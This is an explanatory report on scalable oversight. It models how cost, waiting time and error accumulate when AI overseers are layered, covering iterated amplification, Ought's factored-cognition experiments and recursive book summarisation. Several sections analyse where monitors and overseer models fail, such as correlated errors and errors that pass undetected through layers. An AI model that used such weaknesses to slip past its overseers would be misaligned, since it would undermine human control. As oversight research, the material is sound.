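# How cost, delay and error build up in recursive AI oversight

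## What builds up when oversight is layered

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Developers train and test such systems largely by judging what they produce, and some of that work is too long or too difficult for one person to judge. Many proposed remedies put another overseer between the person and the work. An overseer is a person or model that judges, corrects or rewards another system's work, and it may itself need overseeing.

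An AI's output can be too long for a human to check unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check even one. If a second model points to a few lines that look wrong, a lawyer can quickly decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose. Other work is hard to judge for reasons besides length. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks such as making economic policy as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the situation to judge how an AI system performed them.

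Oversight becomes layered when the model that helps people check answers must itself be checked. In Shah and colleagues' account, people start by rating a model's answers. When the answers become too hard to rate, a model writes critiques to help them, and when the critiques become too hard to assess, another model critiques the critiques. This reasoning sets no limit on the number of layers. Yet each layer adds work, delay and another chance of error, and at some point these may outweigh the layer's benefit, so there may be a maximum useful depth.

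### Four shapes

Overseers can stack in several ways, and the costs differ a good deal between them.

In a *tree*, an overseer splits a question into sub-questions and passes them to assistants, who may split them again. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a version in which each human worker has 15 minutes and a budget of further calls to divide among the sub-questions. With an unlimited budget, the scheme becomes HCH, a theoretical ideal. Checking can branch in the same way. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model splits a written solution in half and keeps halving the pieces to a set depth, looking for errors in every piece.

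A *single path* through such a tree follows only one branch at each level. Debate between two models can work this way, with the argument narrowing to the one sub-question they disagree on.

In a *chain of overseers*, each system helps supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises recursive reward modelling as training models to predict human preferences, then using their feedback to train more capable models, which can give feedback in turn.

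A *series of filters* puts several checks between a piece of work and its consequences. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built one for medical questions, with three tiers modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each tier can settle a case or send it upwards. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most, but this removed three agents, while removing the top tier removed only one.

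### Total work and waiting time

Suppose that every worker in a tree hands down b sub-questions and that there are d layers below the top question. The number of calls, counting each worker once, is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 4 and d = 5, this comes to 1,365 calls, 1,024 of them at the bottom. A sixth layer would bring the total to 5,461. Each added layer multiplies the total by roughly b, and most calls are for the smallest questions.

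Waiting time grows much more slowly than total work if siblings can work at the same time. Each parent acts twice, once to ask its sub-questions and once to combine the answers. In the example, five layers ask, the bottom layer answers, and five layers combine, which makes 11 turns in sequence, or 2d + 1. The whole tree takes 1,706 turns, because 341 parents act twice. The sixth layer adds 4,096 workers but only two turns of waiting. Siblings can work in parallel only if the parent knows all its sub-questions in advance. If each sub-question depends on the answer to the last, siblings must work one after another, and waiting time grows along with total work.

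If a human worker's clock keeps running while they wait for assistants, the entire tree has to fit inside the 15 minutes of the person at the top, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the notes to a fresh worker when the answers arrive, but then anything the earlier worker had in mind and did not write down is lost.

The formula also leaves out the effort of coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on the same tasks, holding the computing budget equal. The overhead relative to a single agent was 58% when team members worked separately, 285% under a central coordinator, and 515% when the members also talked among themselves. Central coordination raised scores on financial analysis by 81%, since several agents could search different sources at once, but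 halved them on a planning game whose steps had to be done in order. These teams were doing tasks rather than overseeing them, but a tree of overseers also has to divide questions and merge answers.

Developers can buy more machine tokens, the fragments of text used to meter a model's use, but attentive human minutes are much harder to add. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, with the share of changes that received a written human comment falling from about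 39% to 21%. The rate at which engineers later reversed changes did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though that is a coarse measure.

Sending more cases to people can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers five hundred actions a day to its human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer tires. A scheme that uses a thousand model calls and one human judgment may therefore be easier to run than one that uses ten human judgments and no model calls.

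It also matters when a developer pays for oversight. Christiano and colleagues propose using a slow tree of overseers to produce training examples, then training one model to give the same answers directly. The finished model doesn't need the tree to answer, so the extra layers are mostly a one-off training cost. A monitor that watches a working agent must run again for every action it checks, so its cost recurs.

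### How errors add up

Let ε be the chance that a single call gives a wrong result when its inputs are right, and let n be the number of calls. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most nε. This holds however the errors are related, but the bound is often very loose, and it is uninformative once nε reaches 1. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies the same idea to n agents whose results go into one answer: the whole system fails at most n times as often as a single agent, and less often if a central hub catches some of the mistakes.

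The survival formula gives an exact figure in return for stronger assumptions. The chance that all n calls are right is

(1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains that per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a right final answer only if the steps fail independently and the answer is right exactly when every step is right. At 99% accuracy per step, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that, by the same formula, small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps at which the chance falls to one half from 69 to about 690.

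The table below shows the figures for a tree with four sub-questions per worker and a 1% error rate per call. The path in the last column contains one call from each level.

| Depth d | Calls in the full tree | Turns in sequence | Chance that the whole tree is right | Chance that one path is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 21 | 5 | 81% | 97% |
| 3 | 85 | 7 | 43% | 96% |
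| 4 | 341 | 9 | 3% | 95% |
| 5 | 1,365 | 11 | about 1 in a million | 94% |

At depth five, the union bound for the whole tree is 13.65, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For the path of six calls, the bound is 6%, almost exactly the true probability of an error. For the full tree to have an even chance of containing no errors, each call would have to fail less than about once in 2,000 times.

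The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that nobody anywhere in the tree makes a mistake. It matters only if every answer must be right, as in a long sum where each part enters the total. An overseer who asks four assistants for considerations for and against a plan may reach the right verdict even if one of them is mistaken. In the scheme of *One-Sided Verification*, many pieces of a solution overlap, and only one search needs to find a serious error. False alarms compound instead. A full binary tree of depth five has 63 pieces, and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each gives a 47% chance of at least one, so the proposed errors need checking too.

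The 94% for a single path also applies only if the path leads to the problem. Somebody has to choose which branch to follow, and the figure doesn't include the chance that they choose the wrong one.

### Absorbed, passed on or magnified

What happens to an error on its way up is therefore at least as important as how often errors start. Let s be the chance that one wrong sub-answer makes its parent's answer wrong. If errors are rare enough that two seldom reach the same parent, the error rate e at one layer leads to a rate of roughly

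ε + b·s·e

at the layer above. Everything turns on the product b·s. Take b = 4 and ε = 1% again. If parents let through one wrong sub-answer in eight, then b·s is one half, and the error rate levels off at 2% however deep the tree becomes. If they let through one in four, b·s is 1 and each layer adds another percentage point, giving 6% at depth five, much as on a single path. If they let through one in two, the contribution inherited from below doubles at every layer and soon swamps the result. On this simple model error sets no limit to depth as long as overseers absorb mistakes faster than branching multiplies them.

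Real systems do lose some errors along the way. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in the output of the first of four models that together wrote financial reports. Without any checking, 60.7% survived into the final report, but they became harder to detect. A false cost figure turned into a false growth rate and then into a confident sentence about the business, and the share of planted errors that a separate model could detect fell from 72.0% after the first stage to 50.9% after the last. An automatic check at the end left 58.4% in place, while checks at every handoff left 16.2%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early checks, because they could pass on corrections and the final check could not. All of the checks could also compare numbers with reference data, which an overseer of difficult work will not often have.

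One error can also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though harder tasks may explain part of that gap. In their own study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In their illustrative model, where a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair, raising the chance of recovery from zero to 25% per step increases survival over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law, and finds that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong.

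In the comparison of agent teams, Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated ones by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. But teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

An overseer may also spoil correct work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had models review answers to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A model reviewing its own answers caught 85% of the errors but wrongly rejected 35% of the correct answers, and the review brought no significant gain. A reviewer from another model family wrongly rejected 2%. The study was a small pilot in which one model produced the answers, but it shows why a layer's error rate has to include false rejections as well as misses.

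### Independent and shared errors

Several overseers are worth more than one only to the extent that they fail on different things. If one filter misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.5%. If the better filter's misses all lie among those of the worse one, both miss 5%, and the worse filter has added nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between the errors, the chance that both overseers accept the same false claim is

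p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

A correlation of 0.26 is enough to raise the joint miss rate in the example from 0.5% to about 2.2%.

That value is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using the models' internal activity to read their verdicts on claims. With one method of reading, choosing two models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate overseer may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family. The overlap is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.

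Shared errors also limit the most obvious fix, which is to repeat each step and take a vote. Voting helped a system complete the task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), but adding votes won't remove a mistake that most of the voters make. More capable models also seem to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities rise. If that trend holds, extra layers will add the least new information on the hardest work, because only the strongest models can oversee it.

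## Iterated amplification and the cost of splitting questions

A tree with four sub-questions per worker and five layers takes 1,365 calls to answer one question. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, aims to train a model that answers about as well as the full tree while running only one layer at a time.

### One layer at a time

The procedure uses a human expert, H, and a model, X, that H can consult a fixed number of times per question. Suppose H has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. H asks one copy of X which design would be more useful, another what each would cost, and a third what could go wrong. H then weighs the answers and writes a verdict. Together, H and the copies of X form the amplified system. The developers train X to predict this system's verdict directly from the question, a step called distillation. With the improved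 X, H can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first X answers at random and can't help H, but H can answer some easy questions alone, so X learns those first. Once X answers them reliably, H can split slightly harder questions into easy ones, X learns the slightly harder ones, and so on. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only a little better than one.

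Asking a person to take part in every training example would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the system records every sub-question, sub-answer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ and X together answer a much larger number of questions.
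4. X trains on those answers.

H can't stop after the first batch, because X's sub-answers change as X improves, and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new ones.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns by imitating the team. The paper also discusses having the amplified system inspect the model as it changes during training. Each inspection would add to the work of oversight.

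### What distillation saves, and what it costs

The ideal behind the procedure is HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Nobody could run HCH, but a tree of consultations cut off at depth d approximates it. If distillation were perfect, each round of training would make X equivalent to a tree one layer deeper.

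A full tree needs b^d calls for one question at the bottom layer alone. In iterated amplification, a training example needs only b calls to the latest model, plus H's own work, because that model replaces the layers below it. Suppose again that b = 4, that H first answers 10,000 questions alone, and that each later round needs 10,000 examples. Five rounds of amplification bring the total to 260,000 calls, including H's. The full tree would use that many on about 190 questions, whereas the trained model answers each new question in a single call. A sixth round would add 50,000 calls once, while a sixth layer of the tree would add 4,096 calls to every question. Training takes additional computation, but this too grows with the number of rounds and not exponentially.

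The developer has to run the rounds in order, because each one needs the model from the round before, so greater depth means longer training. The training questions must cover every kind of sub-question that H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. X never copies the team perfectly, so its mistakes go into the next round as sub-answers.

The simple error model from the previous section carries over, with e as the error rate of the last model and one new term, δ, for the error that distillation adds. The next model's error rate is roughly

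ε + δ + b·s·e.

With ε and δ both at 1% and b·s at one half, the error rate levels off at 4%, compared with 2% without distillation. If b·s is 1, the error rate rises by two percentage points a round and reaches 12% after five rounds. Distillation therefore raises the error rate, but whether the rate levels off or keeps growing still depends on b·s.

The real situation could be worse than this suggests, because all the assistants are copies of one model. If X has learned a misconception, it will probably repeat it wherever a similar sub-question comes up. Christiano's reliability amplification, which repeats each step and takes a vote, would not remove such a shared error. But X keeps training on easy questions throughout. If it corrects an early mistake, the harder answers built on that mistake can improve too, whereas an answer that a tree has already delivered stays the same.

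### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five algorithmic problems, with a short hand-written program in place of the human expert. The program could split each problem into parts, but simply running it recursively would have been an inefficient way to get the answers.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | Follow half the repeats, then the other half from there | 7,000 |
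| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that use one another? | Look up its definition, evaluate the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
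| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

In permutation powering, distillation reduces both the work and the waiting time. To find where an item stands after 32 shuffles, H asks where it stands after 16, and then where an item in that new position would stand after 16 more. Without distillation, the questions keep splitting this way for five levels and end in 32 look-ups. H needs the first answer to ask the second question, so the two can't run in parallel. With a trained X that answers directly, H needs only two questions.

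For shortest path, the full tree of questions would never end, because to find the first step of a route, H begins by asking X that same question. H then compares X's reply with another candidate and keeps whichever seems to lead to the shorter route. This only improves an existing guess, so it needs a model that carries its progress from one round to the next.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, far too many for an expert to provide. Amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, because learning to split a problem is much easier than learning to solve it. Amplification solved all five tasks with what they call "at worst a modest slowdown", needing somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

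The doubling arises because producing the answers takes roughly as much computation as learning from them. Each answer takes between three and ten calls each to X and H′, and X trains on it about ten times. The doubling doesn't depend on the problem's depth, since each answer involves only one level of splitting. A machine running in parallel generated the answers, so training took no longer by the clock.

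On the permutation task, the researchers also tracked accuracy at each depth. X always scored below the team it was imitating, and this gap is the distillation error δ. The team scored slightly lower than X did one level down, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once. X still learned the full-size tasks despite both drops in accuracy.

Some features of the set-up probably helped to contain errors. Problems grew larger only once X predicted its training answers with at least 85% accuracy, and H returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. X's sub-answers came from an average of its recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable in early trials.

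These conditions were very favourable because H's program for splitting problems made no mistakes and always received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. When they announced the work for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to use feedback from actual people.

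### Ought's experiments with short shifts

The research organisation Ought studied factored cognition, its name for solving a hard problem by splitting it into small parts that people can handle separately.

Ought's taxonomy compares the tree of 15-minute workers, which it calls recursion, with a simpler scheme called iteration. Under iteration, workers take turns, and each receives the problem, the work so far and the number of turns left. Under recursion, someone who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 might first ask an assistant for 300 times 5,019. Iteration can take much longer. If 1,365 people took turns, they would need about 341 hours, while the tree of the same size from the previous section has only 11 turns in sequence and would need less than three hours.

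Recursion demands more of the people in it, though. If the person at the top blunders, the whole answer is wrong. Ought also describes a failure in which nobody makes a recognisable mistake. Each person acts sensibly on the little they can see, but no one sees enough to notice that the overall process has gone wrong. A per-call error rate doesn't count such failures, so a tree can do worse than that rate predicts even if everyone in it is careful.

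One remedy in the taxonomy is to keep every question open after someone has answered it. When a later worker corrects an answer, the system marks the answer to the question above as out of date, and somebody revises that answer too. One correction at the bottom may therefore set off a revision at every level up to the top. Storing answers for reuse would save work, but a wrong stored answer would reach every part of the tree that uses it.

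Ought (2018) built two web applications for testing these ideas with people. Mosaic imposed the recursive structure of questions and answers, while Relay let participants decide how to divide the work. In the Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on Project Euler problems, mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared set of notes and code before someone new took over, so the experiment tested iteration along a single line of work.

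The players solved only four of the 40 problems they started. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while the organisers estimated that one player alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. However, the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. The organisers made no controlled comparison with people working alone, and they thought practice might have improved the results.

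One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten-minute shift just to read. The same player got furthest when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Every handover requires time for reading, which takes up a larger share of a shorter shift.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on one problem. One faulty line of code was still there at the end, probably because the program had become too large for anyone to find the fault in a ten-minute shift. Adding players does not help when an error takes longer than one shift to find. In 2019 Ought moved on to tree-shaped experiments in Mosaic, where each participant saw only one sub-question.

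### When the first question is wrong

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), doubts that splitting questions would work even with unlimited labour. In his research agenda *The Plan*, he writes that alignment researchers do not yet know how to break the problem into sub-problems. In the discussion that followed, he argued that HCH would fail for much the same reasons as large bureaucracies. He said that good ways to divide a new problem are scarce, and that a person who lacks the background to answer a question often can't tell which of their assistants has it.

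Wentworth's strongest point is that if the first person's question doesn't convey what they need, nobody lower in the tree can correct it, because only that person knows what they meant. In this report's terms, if the person at the top asks the wrong question with probability p, the chance of a useful answer is at most 1 − p, however many layers there are. Wentworth adds that a question put into words is already an imperfect version of what the person wants to know. He says software engineers often build the wrong thing even after someone has explained the whole problem to them.

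A commenter whom Wentworth addresses as Joe thought the comparison with bureaucracies was misleading. People in a bureaucracy want different things, whereas copies of one person share all their unselfish aims. The person at the top could also pass the question on undivided to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and criticise one another, and everyone asks about possible misunderstandings. Since labour in HCH is free, it could devote more than 99% of its effort to such precautions. On this view, Wentworth had shown that HCH would be inefficient, but it was never meant to be efficient.

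Wentworth replied that precautions help only if someone knows which ones to take. The person at the top could ask the copies which questions to ask, but the copies would face the same problem, and it's unclear where that would end. Watching the system work wouldn't reveal a missing question either, because only someone who already knew the question would notice its absence. The two nearly agreed on what divided them. Joe was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with access to HCH would find the missing questions within a couple of weeks, and Wentworth saw no reason to expect that.

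Joe was less sure about iterated amplification, where such elaborate structures are impractical. He pointed out that with distillation, extra care need only multiply the human training time by a constant, rather than increase it exponentially. But that constant can still be large. If 99% of the effort went into precautions, every useful step would take a hundred times as much effort.

Wentworth accepts that his argument applies equally to a person thinking alone, who may also ask the wrong question. His objection therefore identifies a kind of error that no number of layers will remove, but doesn't show that adding layers makes matters worse at the top level. At lower levels, splitting does create new risks, because every sub-question is another chance to leave out something important. And if H′ has learned from H how to split questions, it is likely to repeat H's blind spots at every level.

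### Recursion with current models

More recent work has mostly used recursion to answer long or complicated questions, without training a new model on the answers each time. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model receives a long text as a stored variable and writes code to search it, split it and call a model on the pieces. By default the recursion is one level deep, so the models that receive the pieces answer directly.

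The first attempt at splitting a question affected the final result, although the models often recovered from a bad split. This mildly supports Joe's side of the argument. But these were well-posed benchmark questions with known answers, so the models could recover by finding a better split, without anyone having to notice that the question itself was wrong.

Models also seem to need a lot of help with splitting tasks. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tested DOLORES, an agent that divides tasks among many separate model calls. Removing the worked examples of how to divide a task lowered its scores by 70% on average. DOLORES usually did better than rival systems, but it used a lot of tokens. One of those rivals, recursive language models, sometimes gave large counting tasks to sub-models that counted unreliably.

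*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments on recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and tested deeper recursion, as the original paper had suggested. The models overthought and made redundant calls, their output formatting broke down, and waiting time and token use rose steeply. A model that splits questions unnecessarily increases b as well as d, so the cost can rise faster than the simple formula suggests for a fixed b.

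Distillation has also come back into use, to a limited extent. *Recursive Language Models* reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, improved after training on records of recursive runs by a much larger one. This was a single step from a stronger teacher to a weaker student, whereas in iterated amplification the teacher is a team built from the student itself, and the step has to work repeatedly.

OpenAI's later work on summarising whole books combined splitting with human feedback on a real task. But no published experiment seems to have taken a current language model through many rounds of amplification and distillation on questions that people can't check. The finding that amplification only about doubles the computation per question still comes from five toy problems with a flawless rule for splitting them. We don't yet know how many wrong sub-answers people or language models would catch,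 if they did the splitting, before the next model learned from them.

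## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked whether people could train a model to summarise entire novels without reading the books themselves. Unlike the toy problems of 2018, this task had no perfect rule for splitting it up and no single right answer. The OpenAI team included Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification.

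### From passages to a whole book

A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, a page or two of text. The language model GPT-3 summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarises those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, summarises the results in groups of up to eight, and so on until one summary covers the book. An average book has about 200 passage summaries and 20 summaries on the next layer up. Most books need three layers above the passage summaries, and a few need four or more.

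The length of the book fixes the number of passages, so this tree doesn't grow rapidly with depth as the earlier ones did. Each further layer is about a tenth the size of the one below, so roughly nine in ten calls summarise the passages themselves. Wu and colleagues therefore saw little to gain from distillation. A model that summarised the book in one step would still have to read all of it, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

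A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many of the preceding summaries from the same layer as will fit. Each summary therefore has to wait for the one before it. With 200 passages, that makes about 203 sequential steps, whereas independent passages would need only four. Errors can also spread within a layer, because a wrong summary of one passage can mislead the model about the next.

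### Feedback on small pieces

Paid labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared two summaries the model had written of the same text and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Labellers also wrote and compared summaries at the upper layers, where they worked from summaries that a model had written. Training began with passages near the start of a book, moved on to the first summary that joins them, and then covered the whole tree.

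A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. Labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 small tasks. They usually compared three summaries of a passage in one sitting, which brought the time per comparison down to 1.8 minutes, against 6.5 minutes to read a passage and write a summary.

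Splitting the book saved time only because the labellers judged a sample of the pieces and the model applied what it had learned to the rest. A passage takes about 2.5 minutes to read, and comparing two summaries of it takes another 1.5. At that rate, judging 200 passages would take more than 13 hours, as long as reading and summarising the whole book. Someone who wanted assurance about one particular summary would therefore save nothing by checking every piece.

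### What readers of the books thought

For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best version of the largest model (175 billion parameters) received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and their actions. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

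The 175-billion-parameter model scored 41.5 for word overlap on BookSum, a separate collection of books with reference summaries, while the 6-billion-parameter model scored 36.8. The larger model also gained more from reinforcement learning, compared with plain imitation.

Training on lower layers carried over well to higher ones. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary combining them summarised whole books about as well as a model trained on the full tree. Extra training on passages also tended to improve the ratings of summaries one layer up.

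Feedback on the upper layers, however, seemed to add nothing. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues offer several explanations. Labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so feedback from higher up was noisier. Only about a third of the full-tree training went to passages, although passages make up most of the tree. Yet the last model did worse on every layer, and the team could not rule out a bug or bad luck. The experiment therefore leaves open whether human feedback gets less useful towards the top of the tree.

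### Mistakes that no upper layer could see

Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the separate steps that produced them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating at each layer. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, so a summary that repeated a false statement from that text counted as accurate.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Even if every later summary were faithful to the summaries below it, this error could still reach the summary of the whole book.

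In the simple error model, s is the chance that a wrong answer makes its parent answer wrong. An overseer who never sees the book can lower s by spotting contradictions. Otherwise, s falls only because summarising drops details. Each summary is five to ten times shorter than its input, so it leaves out most details, true or false. This removes false details but also causes more omissions.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives a formula for the omissions. A finding at the bottom reaches the top only if every summary on its path includes it. If each summary includes it with probability r, its chance of surviving d summaries is r^d, which is one in eight for r = 1/2 and d = 3. This probability r usually falls as more items compete for space in one summary. If r = 1/b when b items compete, then on average one finding reaches the top whatever the shape of the tree. Merging more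 summaries at once to reduce the number of layers would not raise that average.

Some information is even more likely to be lost. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build up through details that are each too small to mention. A summary of the whole book could therefore miss the point even if the summary of every passage were perfect.

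In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe a remedy in which labellers would summarise or judge the whole stretch of the book. They would use the lower-level summaries only as an aid, and could return to the original text when those summaries were contradictory or confusing. The team didn't do this because its models couldn't take in enough text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder. The remedy also depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, so it is unlikely to catch a plausible error, such as a mistaken report of a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel.

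### Summaries of summaries against one long read

Many newer models can read a whole book at once, so researchers can compare the tree of summaries with a single long read. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) made this comparison on collections of roughly a hundred documents. On one collection, a small Llama model recovered 31.8% of the content of the reference summaries, by an automatic measure, when it read everything at once, and 14.5% when it merged summaries in layers. The gap was much smaller on two collections of news, at 18.1% against 15.5% and 39.1% against 33.8%. One author also ranked summaries of 62 examples without knowing which method had produced them. Layered merging was best 13 times and worst 44 times, while the full read was best 28 times and worst 10.

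The intermediate summaries often contained the right information. The best one usually covered more of the reference than either the final summary or the full read did. Picking the best one afterwards biases this comparison in favour of the lower layers, but the examples show what was lost. One intermediate summary reported that Venezuela's ambassador to Italy had resigned because he couldn't pay his staff. The final summary mentioned a humanitarian crisis and diplomatic efforts but left out the ambassador. Names and numbers tended to be lost first. Merging larger batches at once barely helped, much as the formula above suggests.

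Wu and colleagues had seen a similar loss near the top of their own summary trees. When a separate model answered questions about a book from its summaries alone, it scored 21.0 when given the layer of summaries just below the top and 18.5 when given the final summary. The lower layer contains more text, so some loss was inevitable.

The loss depends on the kind of information. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measured what an AI system retained of a conversation after three rounds of summarising, each shrinking the text to a sixth. The system kept 62.0% of general knowledge, but only 36.3% of corrections to its way of working and 31.5% of facts about particular events. New conversations arrived between rounds and competed for space, which made the test harsher than summarising a book from summaries of its parts. The corrections and particular events may well be what matters to an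 overseer.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, identify three sources of loss when a text is split among several model workers: information that depends on more than one piece, workers' errors on their own pieces, and errors in merging the results. The shares of the score that survive each stage multiply, so keeping 90%, 80% and 90% leaves about 65%. A single model reading the whole text avoids the first and third losses but makes more errors as the text grows. If its errors grow faster than the text does, splitting must do better beyond some length. At 128,000 tokens, splitting matched or beat the strongest single read on five of six tasks, including summarising. It failed when models had to guess which character in a script was speaking, because the clues were scattered across the text.

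These results are hard to reconcile with those of Pratapa and Mitamura. Xu and colleagues merged only once, but larger batches hardly helped in Pratapa and Mitamura's study, so the number of layers may not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' system also had a planner that gave the workers instructions based on what the next layer would require. For example, if the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each worker must return its two smallest numbers, not just its second-smallest.

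Wu and colleagues also tested such instructions in a small trial, giving the model a question about the book at every step. The final summary contained the correct answer for 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 without the instruction. But each new question required running the whole tree of summaries again.

### Looking past the layer below

An upper layer can avoid these losses if it can consult the original. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested a remedy close to the one in the appendix. At each merge, they gave the model the summaries from the layer below and sentences copied from the source. With the larger of two Llama models, a score for factual agreement with expert summaries of books rose from 42.2 to 45.6. The copied sentences alone scored only 23.5, because they focused on minor scenes and lost the overall story.

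Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. When merging used supporting sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging. These percentages fit summaries of about 22 claims each, so the difference may be only three claims. Each layer could draw only on sentences kept by the layer below, so a sentence dropped at the bottom was unavailable to every layer above.

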